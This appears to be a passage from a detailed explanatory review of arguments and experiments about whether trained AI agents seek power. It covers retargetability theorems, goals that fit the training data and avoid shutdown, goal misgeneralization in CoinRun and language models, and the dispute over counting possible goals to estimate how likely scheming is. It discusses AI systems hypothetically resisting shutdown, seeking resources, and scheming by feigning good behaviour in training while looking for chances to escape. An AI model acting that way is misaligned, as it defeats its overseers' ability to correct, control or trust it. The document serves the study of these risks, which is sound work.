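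Such a procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single reshuffle turns every setting θ that makes the agent more likely to end up in A than in B into one that makes B more likely than A. A majority of n to one requires n such reshuffles, no two of which can ever produce the same setting, and the closure condition applies to each of them.

Many procedures besides maximising reward are retargetable. In the Pac-Man table, an agent that always chose the outcome with the lowest value would die in only two of the six arrangements, because the 0 falls on a fruit in the other four. An agent that picks among the three outcomes at random survives two times in three, whatever its utility function. A procedure that always picks death is not retargetable, because changing θ has no effect on it.

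Turner and Tadepalli's most detailed example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They suppose the agent gets a fixed reward for each item it holds at the end, and that the training algorithm explores well enough to reach the first three rooms beyond the starting one. An agent that never leaves the first room can finish with nothing or with a key, while one that leaves can also finish with a sword or with both items.

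Suppose the weights are all positive and different. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if training produces an agent that stays in the first room, the key must have a larger weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights would then make the agent leave to get the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable away from the first room. But by their own list of outcomes, an agent that maximised this reward would leave even without the swap. If the key has weight 5 and the sword has weight 2, staying gives a reward of 5, while leaving lets the agent finish with both for a reward of 7. Leaving is better under every positive weighting, much as hoarding is in StarCraft.

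In the same game, retargetability depends on the algorithm's ability. DQN, an influential algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere has no effect on what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because a useful training method has to work for many different tasks. They speculate that once training methods are good enough, most settings of the reward will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

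But a developer who can steer training towards many outcomes can also steer it towards a harmless one. Retargetability means that the developer's choice of reward affects the outcome, and LeCun relied on this in 2019. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results are not concerning if the AI is aligned with human interests, and seem less concerning if a procedure is retargetable only over individual actions and not over final outcomes.

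Turner was bolder in his doctoral dissertation from the same year, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He borrowed an example from Marvin Minsky in which a machine turns the Earth into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. He anticipated the protest that no designer would be foolish enough to give a machine such a narrow objective, and answered that the outcome would be much the same for "the vast majority of possible formal AI objectives". This answers a question about what designers would choose with a claim about most possible objectives, which is the inference that step 4 of the objection blocks.

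### Goals worth paying for

A better answer to the protest is that the goals people will pay for are mostly ones that resources help to achieve. Its main premises are in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation, mainly because such systems would be so useful. He adds that control over resources such as money, computing power, energy and skilled labour helps with a very wide variety of objectives. Together, these claims suggest that companies will want systems that can do difficult things, and that resources help with most of those things. Thorstad, who rejects the wider argument, describes this part of it as the claim that it is hard to find useful goals for which power has no value.

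This version of the reply doesn't depend on permutations, and Carlsmith's main evidence comes from an experiment with designed rewards. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders got rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team got anything for touching the objects, yet both learned to control them. The hiders walled themselves in with blocks, and when the seekers began using ramps to get over the walls, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first.

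So resources can matter for a reward that doesn't mention them. But a competitive game is a favourable case for the reply, since one side may benefit from keeping an object from the other even if it has no use for the object itself. Carlsmith also points out that the researchers were not trying to discourage this behaviour and had probably designed the environment to see whether it would emerge.

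The reply is less convincing for tasks with a definite end point. Suppose success is worth 1, an agent already succeeds with probability q, and its objective includes a penalty of c for acquiring more resources. The extra resources can add at most 1 − q, so they are worth acquiring only if c is less than that. If an agent books flights correctly 99 per cent of the time, any penalty above 0.01 outweighs the benefit. An agent that invests for profit has no such limit. If its returns are proportional to its capital, doubling the capital doubles the reward, and the agent then has the same incentive to double it again.

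A definite end point is not enough, however, if the objective leaves out the cost. Proving a single conjecture has a clear end point, but Minsky's machine maximizes only its probability of success. When c is zero, even a tiny increase in that probability justifies another computer. Commercial tasks usually have some cost built in, because customers pay for computing time and want results by a deadline. But the agent's objective may not include that cost, or may not include it in enough detail to cover costs to other people.

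How much an agent must give up to acquire power also depends on its abilities. Carlsmith uses this to answer the observation that many people seem uninterested in power. He says most people wouldn't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. In the inequality above, a more capable agent might face a smaller c and so find more kinds of power worth having. This is a good reason not to infer much about more capable systems from the restraint of weak ones. A penalty that designers write into the objective is different, because it doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more capable.

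Carlsmith also allows that a flawed goal need not lead to power-seeking. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because its objectives are faulty, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. Such a system might make very sophisticated plans and still give a very low score to any plan that involves gaining unauthorised control. He suspects that building systems like this is about as hard as giving them good objectives. If so, the useful-goals reply depends on how often developers get the limits of an objective wrong.

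Even where resources help, an agent may not pursue them far. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He therefore separates the claim that agents will seek some power from the claim that they will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. The economic argument supports the first claim for many useful goals. Supporting the second would require showing that nothing else in the agent's objective outweighs the gain.

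Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals. But he doubts that the idea predicts much on its own, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something substantial about its final goals. He thinks it predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That fits Carlsmith's cheque, since the differences between goals matter less when one option would help with nearly all of them with little downside.

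### "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target"

The theorems and the useful-goals reply are both easiest to apply to an agent that pursues its reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argued that training does not generally produce such an agent. His argument starts from what the reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, the network tries an action a in state s, receives a reward R, and then changes its adjustable values w by an amount proportional to

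R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to change w to make that action more probable. The reward only scales the step in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it. The formula doesn't require the network to represent the reward or to want more of it.

The reward for an outcome has no effect on training if the agent never reaches that outcome. DQN would learn the same behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge whether a sword in a room it never reaches were worth five points or five million. A huge number of reward functions can therefore lead to the same trained agent, so a majority of reward functions need not correspond to a majority of agents. Once training stops, the formula no longer applies, and the agent's behaviour in a new situation depends on whatever the earlier updates built into the network.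 Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely for a trained agent's goals.

This weakens the objection as well as the theorems, because even a well-chosen reward may produce the wrong goal. Turner's dissertation describes, and Carlsmith also mentions, how agents rewarded for completing tasks might learn to value staying alive and gaining resources for their own sake, because doing so went along with success in training. Useful tasks could then lead to power-seeking without any mistake in the reward, though both writers offer this only as a scenario.

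In May 2023, Turner gave his post on realistic objectives much the same warning he gave *The More Power At Stake*. He still called the post beautiful, but he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had thoroughly absorbed *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He was less critical of his work with Tadepalli, which he said had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically. In a 2024 memo, however, he criticised the wider practice of counting goals.

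Turner also conceded an old argument with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Ngo had said that the set of goals agents might learn is very different from the set of reward functions. For instance, neural networks might readily learn to follow rules and only rarely learn to plan towards outcomes, whatever reward they get. Turner had defended his theorems as a simplified model to build on, but he later wrote that failing to listen to Ngo was a serious error that made his work much less impactful.

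He thought the theorems could still be informative about a utility function that a trained agent represents internally and uses to plan. D would then have to contain the goals that training might produce, which developers do not write down.

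## Goals that fit the training data, 2022–2023

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) accept much of the objection. They write that the goals an agent learns "are not chosen at random from the set of all possible rewards", because training shapes them to reflect what people want. They therefore count only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They prove that in one kind of new situation, most of those goals still make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

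### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. They assume that training gives the agent a goal and that some reward function represents this goal, though not necessarily the one the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's action in each visited state is the best one available.

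For the robot that always found the coffee in the kitchen, the set of goals that fit the training data includes bringing coffee and bringing whatever is on the kitchen counter. It excludes staying out of the kitchen, because the robot kept going there. But it also includes bringing coffee in this building and smashing cups in every other building, since the robot has never been anywhere else.

### Why most of these goals avoid shutdown

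In the proof, the agent arrives in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to more new states. No state has a negative reward, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.

Since training never reached these states, swapping their rewards does not change what the agent did or earned in training. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the swap turns one training-compatible goal into another. This gives them the closure condition that Turner and Tadepalli's count requires.

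They then compare shutdown with a recurrent state, which some policy is certain to return to. Let a be the reward for shutdown, b the reward for the recurrent state, and V the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits discounted. If shutdown is optimal, a must be at least bV. As the discount rate γ approaches 1, V grows without limit. For a patient enough agent, V is therefore greater than 1, and a must be greater than b unless both are zero and the agent has no preference. Swapping the two rewards gives the agent b for shutting down and aV for going to the recurrent state. Since aV > a > b, shutdown is no longer optimal.

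For example, suppose the agent can enter the recurrent state at once and stay there. With γ = 0.9, V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If shutdown has a reward of 20 and the recurrent state a reward of 1, shutting down yields 20 and staying on yields 10. After the swap, shutting down yields 1 and staying on yields 200.

Each recurrent state has its own swap, and each swap produces a different goal because it puts the high reward in a different place. If n recurrent states meet the condition on V, at least n training-compatible goals avoid shutdown for every one that favours it. The share that avoids shutdown is therefore at least n/(n + 1), which is 50 per cent for n = 1, 90 per cent for n = 9 and 99 per cent for n = 99.

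The share of goals that avoid shutdown can be much higher than the guaranteed minimum. Suppose there is a single recurrent state, V = 10, and both rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then optimal only if a is at least ten times b, which happens 5 per cent of the time. So 95 per cent of these goals avoid shutdown, although the guarantee for n = 1 is only one half.

### What the proof assumes

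Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal in training
- this goal is a random choice from the training-compatible set
- the environment has finitely many states and actions
- rewards are never negative
- the discount factor is high
- the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state

The high discount factor is easy to accept. If the agent can settle in a state ten steps further away than shutdown, a γ of 0.84 is enough to make V greater than 1. In well-known experiments with the video game CoinRun, the agents had a γ of 0.999, which would keep V above 1 even for a state about 6,900 steps away.

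The ban on negative rewards matters more to the proof than to the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −1, the recurrent state has −2, and V is 10. Shutting down yields −1 and staying on yields −20. Swapping the two rewards changes these returns to −2 and −10, so the agent shuts down either way and the argument fails. If rewards are as likely to be negative as positive, an agent with one recurrent state prefers shutdown half the time. But a very patient agent with ten such states needs only one with a positive reward to prefer staying on, and if the signs are independent, all ten are negative about once in a thousand draws.

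The result depends much more on the random choice of goal. If training makes some goals up to k times as likely as others, the guarantee falls to n/(n + k), as it does when goals in an orbit have unequal weights.

The separation between old and new states matters just as much, because it allows every reward in the comparison to be swapped. The shutdown state must also be new. If developers switch the agent off during training, they may constrain how it values shutdown, and the swap may then produce a goal that doesn't fit the training record.

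The proof also seems to require that the agent can't reach unvisited states from training states. If it could, a swap might give an unvisited state such a large reward that the agent's behaviour in training would no longer be optimal for the new goal, and that goal would drop out of the set. This problem doesn't arise in CoinRun, because each level is a separate game.

Even when all six assumptions hold, the result applies only to situations of this form. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that such situations are common or that an agent's behaviour in them would be catastrophic.

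### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

Krakovna and Kramar use CoinRun to illustrate their set. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the agent a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps and became good at reaching the coin.

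The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. The developers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, so a better reward for those training levels would not have helped.

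An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude policy of always moving right, with random jumps. The researchers thought the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, whose baseline was the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin.

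When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it in the test levels, and more randomization helped further. Randomization helped less in a similar maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. When the cheese could be anywhere within a small region there, the agent still used location as a guide, and it relied on location less only once the region was quite large.

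Two other experiments are closer to the question of power, because the agents learned to collect something that had only been useful as a means. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents to gather apples in a grid with monsters, where they could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained only on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone.

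These are small examples of the scenario in Turner's dissertation, in which agents come to value resources for their own sake. However, the keys and shields gave the agents no power over anyone. Longer training games also eliminated the shield-collecting, because the agents then encountered situations without monsters.

The CoinRun results also bear on the assumption that an agent learns a single goal. The training method used two components, an actor that picks moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So the two components had learned different goals, neither of which was the coin. A reward for moving right could still describe what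 the agent did, so this does not refute Krakovna and Kramar, but nobody could have found that reward by looking at the critic.

### Random choice in untrained states

Krakovna and Kramar count only training-compatible goals, which deals with the most obvious form of the objection, that developers choose rewards for a purpose. However, they still treat goals as randomly chosen in the states that training never reached, even though inductive bias and human data affect what an agent does there.

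CoinRun is evidence against a uniform choice among the goals that fit the training data. Krakovna and Kramar mention two types of goal that fit the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end. By their definition, the set also contains goals such as reaching the end if the coin is there and standing still otherwise, or jumping on the third enemy from the left. Nearly all goals in the set would send the agent neither to the coin nor reliably to the end of the level. If training picked evenly among these goals, the behaviour the experimenters saw would have been extremely unlikely.

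The success of the 2 per cent remedy is even harder to explain by counting goals. The levels with displaced coins rule out going right as a goal, but an enormous number of strange goals still fit every training level and differ from getting the coin elsewhere. The agents learned to go for the coin anyway. Langosco and colleagues say that misgeneralization depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the model and training algorithm lead the agent to a misleading substitute, which will often be simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback.

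Armstrong and colleagues' proprietary algorithm, ACE, used unlabelled images from 50 test levels to produce only two hypotheses about the reward, which matched getting the coin and going right. A person could then choose between them with a single comparison of two pictures. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 per cent. The method's developers reported these figures themselves, and the game is simple. But if inductive bias reduces a vast set of compatible goals to a few serious candidates, a small amount of human feedback can help a lot.

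Thorstad makes the objection with the example of someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake. The person could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. Even if the situation is new to them, these options are not equally likely, because the person has already learned about theft and about snakes. He argues that trained AI systems also learn features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A system that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar cases might also honour them in new ones.

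A random choice of rewards is easier to defend for states outside training than for the set of all rewards. Developers know which reward they chose and can watch what the agent does in training, so they have no reason to treat either as random. They have no such evidence about a situation the agent has never met. Krakovna and Kramar call the random choice a simplifying assumption and ask for research on how likely it is to hold. Their claim is also modest in one respect, because a model that cannot predict where an agent will go may still correctly predict that it won't switch itself off.

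But ignorance alone doesn't justify counting states. If an agent judges new situations by features it learned in training, the number of recurrent states may matter as little as the number of states in Dreamland. We can also predict without counting states that the CoinRun agent would avoid shutdown, since an agent switched off halfway through a level can't reach the right-hand end. This is the useful-goals reply again, and the same goal gives the agent little reason to stay on once it reaches the end.

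Thorstad's argument works best for situations that resemble the training data in relevant ways. He accepts that it might be worrying if current training gives systems little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that including both could improve safety. One can check how much of either the training data contains. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) also avoids the random choice, by starting from an agent that does not resist shutdown and examining how fragile that behaviour is.

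More recent experiments suggest that choices in untrained states follow a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects of a particular colour and shape. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had not appeared in training. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs these scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

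This consistency fits the assumption that trained agents have something like a goal. An agent that gave each object a random value would also choose consistently, so the consistency does not count against a random choice of goal. The scores also depended on training, which does count against it. The agents tended to prefer objects that shared features with those they had trained on, particularly shape, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. These agents were as simple as those in CoinRun, and none had the option of shutting down.

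### From game agents to language models

The CoinRun agents were small networks that each took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor, and they were trained without any human text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues reported an early example from a language model. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values before answering. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question, although its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables.

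*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer counterpart of CoinRun. The correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the biased training set was option A, and the language models learned to choose by position. They also did this on data outside the training set. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent solved every grid puzzle that required a key to open a door, but it was also prone to distraction by goal-like objects that had no use. The researchers suggest that it may have picked up associations from its training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. If so, its behaviour in a new setting came partly from human data, which the theorem leaves out.

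Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a language model that would misgeneralize. They taught a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. At first the model chose each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on label A alone raised its accuracy there from 0.40 to 0.63. Its accuracy on label B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical, because training had selected Alice, who refused questions with that label.

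The researchers call this construction artificial, and it is no guide to how often ordinary models fail in this way. But they also analyse what happens when training rewards two policies equally, as it did with reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. In their mathematical model, a system chooses among fixed policies with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and reinforcement learning adjusts only the weights. Let r\* be the highest average training reward of any policy, and r̄ the average for the whole mixture. For two policies i and j that both achieve r\*, the gradient gives

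rate of change of log(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r\* − r̄)

If the system starts with a preference for policy i, the right-hand side is positive until training has eliminated the worse policies, so training strengthens that preference even though the two policies earn the same reward. In a language model, the initial weights would come largely from pretraining on human text.

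## The dispute over counting possible goals, 2023–2024

Krakovna and Kramar choose a goal at random from those that fit the training record. Nearly any long-term goal fits that record if the agent behaves well in training because it expects good behaviour to bring it power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such an agent a schemer. He means power in the everyday sense, for the AI itself or for other AIs. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both give whatever answers score well in training, so their records would be the same.

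Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than a human, understands its own situation, and is trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks. He based this estimate partly on a count of possible goals. In February 2024 two critics replied that such counts are no evidence, and Turner soon applied the same criticism to his own theorems.

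### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the span over which training directly shapes its behaviour. He considers four kinds of model that would score well. One wants gold coins, as the developers intended. Another wants something that nearly always comes with gold coins, much as the end wall came with the coin in CoinRun. A third wants the reward itself. These three each need a fairly specific goal. The fourth, the schemer, can want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them beyond the end of the episode and playing along in training is a good way to get them.

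The strict counting argument says that most of the possible models that score well are schemers, so, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer. The theorems start with the same kind of count. In the Pac-Man table, four of six arrangements favour survival, and here most of the high-scoring goals favour scheming. But Turner and Tadepalli stopped at the count, while the strict argument also assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the individual models.

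Carlsmith presents this argument without relying on it. He says he isn't sure how to make sense of the last step, and he compares the argument to claiming that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. As a toy example, he supposes there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't. If each step of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's values a little at a time, can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps offset the whole ratio, just as ten yes-or-no decisions offset a ratio of a thousand to one. He believes a very large training run might have more than a million steps.

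If a schemer and an honest model earn exactly the same reward on every task, the halving doesn't help, even over a million training steps. Carlsmith thinks their rewards would differ, because a schemer has to work out how good behaviour serves its long-term goal and keep looking for chances to escape. This extra reasoning may reduce its reward, and developers could make it lose more by putting models under more time pressure. He also points out that a model can't behave well as a strategy until it understands that it is in training. Before then, training penalizes its goal whenever the goal leads it to give up reward.

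Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain his doubts about treating all models as equally likely. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where he ate. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food is ten in eleven. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and someone who doesn't know his tastes might start closer to even odds between the cuisines. Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants still matters somewhat, because a larger number means more variation in quality. Similarly, training may favour or disfavour schemers as a class, however many there are.

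So he falls back on what he calls the hazy counting argument, which he says is the one that actually influences his view. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong explanation of why training would avoid it. He calls this "unprincipled and informal". The number of goals makes scheming a hypothesis worth taking seriously but doesn't determine how likely it is. He would not, for example, give the same weight to the possibility that a model plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises.

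### The same count applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. On new problems, a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits (matches the training examples but fails elsewhere) can do almost anything. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalize, so by the strict argument training should produce a network that overfits.

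Their example comes from an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can take 10,000 values, so there are 100 million problems, and the sum can take 19,999 values. The network trained on 992 problems. Once those answers are fixed, the other 99,999,008 are free, and the number of functions that fit the training data is

19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

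A function drawn uniformly at random from this set has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right, so it would typically get about 5,000 right out of nearly 100 million. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Using logarithms gives a share of roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalize to new sums, so training is very different from drawing uniformly from the functions that fit.

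The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse, since they can represent more of the functions that fail. But Belrose and Pope cite the finding that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones, and never worse, if the starting values and learning rate are adjusted to the width.

Networks can also represent the bad functions, so an inability to do so cannot explain the result. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data, but their accuracy on new data was below 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent. Many of the bad networks had internal values quite close to those found by ordinary training.

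Belrose and Pope think the parody works equally well against the hazy argument, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent. This figure isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25 per cent, because Carlsmith assumes a goal-directed model that understands its situation.

Turner had read a draft of their post, and he made much the same case in a memo for a retreat. He argued that counting how many functions have some property doesn't show that gradient descent will probably find one that has it. In a footnote he joked that he was something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, citing the 2021 paper on optimal policies and the later one with Tadepalli as his credentials.

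The joke is a little unfair to the papers, because their theorems are still correct and the second paper's conclusion depends on how a training method responds to changes in its settings. But as a judgment of the papers' use in forecasting, the joke amounts to the researcher who proved the theorems accepting step 4 of the objection.

Turner limited the memo's main claim to language models pretrained on text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback. He excluded systems deliberately trained to be autonomous agents, and he still worried that people would turn language models into agents and instruct them to carry out large projects. These are substantial exceptions, since companies now train models to complete long tasks on their own.

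### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the fault in both counts to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how we list the outcomes. In one puzzle they mention, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of any length up to one metre. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do, since halving the side divides the volume by eight. We would have to know something about how the factory works to choose between the two answers.

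Belrose and Pope argue that dice, which seem to support the principle, land on each face equally often because people make them that way. Even with dice, the result depends on which possibilities are counted. If every orientation a die passes through in the air were an equally likely resting position, dice would often come to rest on a corner.

They also consider a possible repair based on the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion to apply indifference only to variables that explain the others. If an AI had a separate slot for its goal, and that goal determined its behaviour, one could apply indifference to the goal without applying it to the behaviour. The argument from counting goals would then still work, even though the argument from counting functions failed.

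Belrose and Pope reject this picture of a mind. They argue that a network learns context-dependent habits, which people later summarize by attributing a goal to it. They add that a general-purpose system with a replaceable goal would be inefficient to learn, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its current task.

To show how little an inner objective may tell us, they imagine a hospital planner that generates operation plans with a language model and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. If the number of plans is enormous, they expect the chosen plan to fool the classifier, for example by cleaning the operating room over and over and never operating. They don't expect it to involve blackmailing the hospital, because nothing in the classifier's training on ordinary medical plans would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.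 This is a good reason to doubt that a badly chosen objective always leads to a search for power. But the planner gets no feedback on whether its plans work. An agent that developers reward for results over many steps does get that feedback, so it can learn which actions, including acquiring resources, bring results.

Carlsmith answered in the comments that he had yet to see a better account of how to reason under this kind of ignorance. If one of a town's thousand inhabitants is a murderer and we know nothing more, most of us would spread our suspicion widely, and it's hard to explain why without something like the principle of indifference. He also thought that goals could be more than summaries of behaviour. Someone who books a flight to get to New York represents both that aim and how the flight serves it, and an AI might plan in the same way.

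### Counting programs and network settings

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher whom Carlsmith cites for an earlier version of the counting argument, accepted part of the criticism. He wrote in the comments that counting functions is never sound. He argued that the count should be over programs, or over settings of a network's parameters, many of which compute the same function. Adding remarks or useless code to a short program doesn't change what it does, so a simple function corresponds to far more programs than a complicated one.

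In the addition problem, suppose a program has room for 100,000 bits and a routine for adding takes 1,000 of them. The other 99,000 can be anything, so there are 2^99,000 programs that add. A program that memorizes the 992 training answers needs about 14.3 bits for each, or roughly 14,200 in all, which leaves at most 85,800 free. Even if those free bits can produce any behaviour on new problems, the programs that add outnumber those that memorize by about 2^13,200 to one.

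A count of programs therefore predicts that networks will generalize, so the parody doesn't refute it. Hubinger thinks such a count can still support concern about schemers. When a commenter asked him whether instrumental convergence was an equally unsound counting argument, he replied that it gives meaningful evidence of danger as long as one counts algorithms. The power-seeking theorems count reward functions, so by that standard they don't provide this evidence.

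Belrose objected that gradient descent adjusts the parameter settings of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger conceded that measures of program length are badly wrong about neural networks in some respects. He said he would be very happy to count the settings of actual networks, but that nobody yet understands them well enough to do so effectively. Turner doubted that the argument had ever been about settings. Hubinger had said in a talk that there was essentially one way to build a model that shares human goals exactly, even though a great many settings would produce that model.

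A single artificial neuron can be small enough to count every possible setting. Suppose it has two inputs, each on or off, and three adjustable values, each −1, 0 or 1, which gives 27 settings. The neuron takes the first value, adds the second if the first input is on, adds the third if the second input is on, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. Suppose also that the training data contain two examples, one with both inputs off and one with only the first on, and that the answer in both is no.

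Four functions fit these examples, one for each way of answering the two remaining cases. Counting functions gives each a probability of 25 per cent. But 15 of the 27 settings fit the examples, and 12 of those 15 produce the function that always answers no, so choosing at random among the 15 gives that function a probability of 80 per cent. A small design change, making the neuron also answer yes to a total of exactly zero, would lower this to 67 per cent.

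In a real network the values vary almost continuously, so the count of settings becomes a volume in the space of possible values, weighted by how developers choose the starting values. Carlsmith cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues for the idea that gradient descent approximates Bayesian sampling, which here means drawing values at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data, as in the neuron example. If the approximation is good, training will usually find the functions that fill the most volume. It could also explain why ordinary training avoids the bad networks that Goldstein's group found close by, if those networks fill very little of the space.

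Carlsmith also cites Mingard for evidence that random parameter values favour simple functions even before training begins, though he says he hasn't investigated this in depth. Turner mentions similar evidence in his memo and thinks volume in parameter space is a far more appropriate measure. He writes that to rescue the argument for scheming, someone would have to estimate how much of that space leads to schemers. That requires knowing both what each network does and how many ways there are to implement it. Neither side offered such an estimate.

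Belrose would not call this kind of calculation a counting argument, because it uses the actual distribution from which developers draw the starting values and so doesn't rely on the principle of indifference. This part of the disagreement is mostly about what "counting argument" means. Everyone in the exchange accepted that possible outcomes must be weighted according to how networks learn.

### What successful generalization shows about goals

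Carlsmith's best answer to the overfitting parallel is that schemers generalize too. An overfitting network fails on new problems, so an ordinary test exposes it. A schemer passes the test because it pursues the same goal there as in training, and so still has a reason to give the answers that score well. Good test results are therefore strong evidence against overfitting but, on their own, very weak evidence against scheming.

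Carlsmith extended the restaurant analogy. Suppose Bob played golf last week, although his city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. This shows that counting venues was a poor way to predict his leisure activities, but not that he avoids Chinese restaurants. Carlsmith argued that to use the overfitting result against scheming, Belrose and Pope would need to identify the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it.

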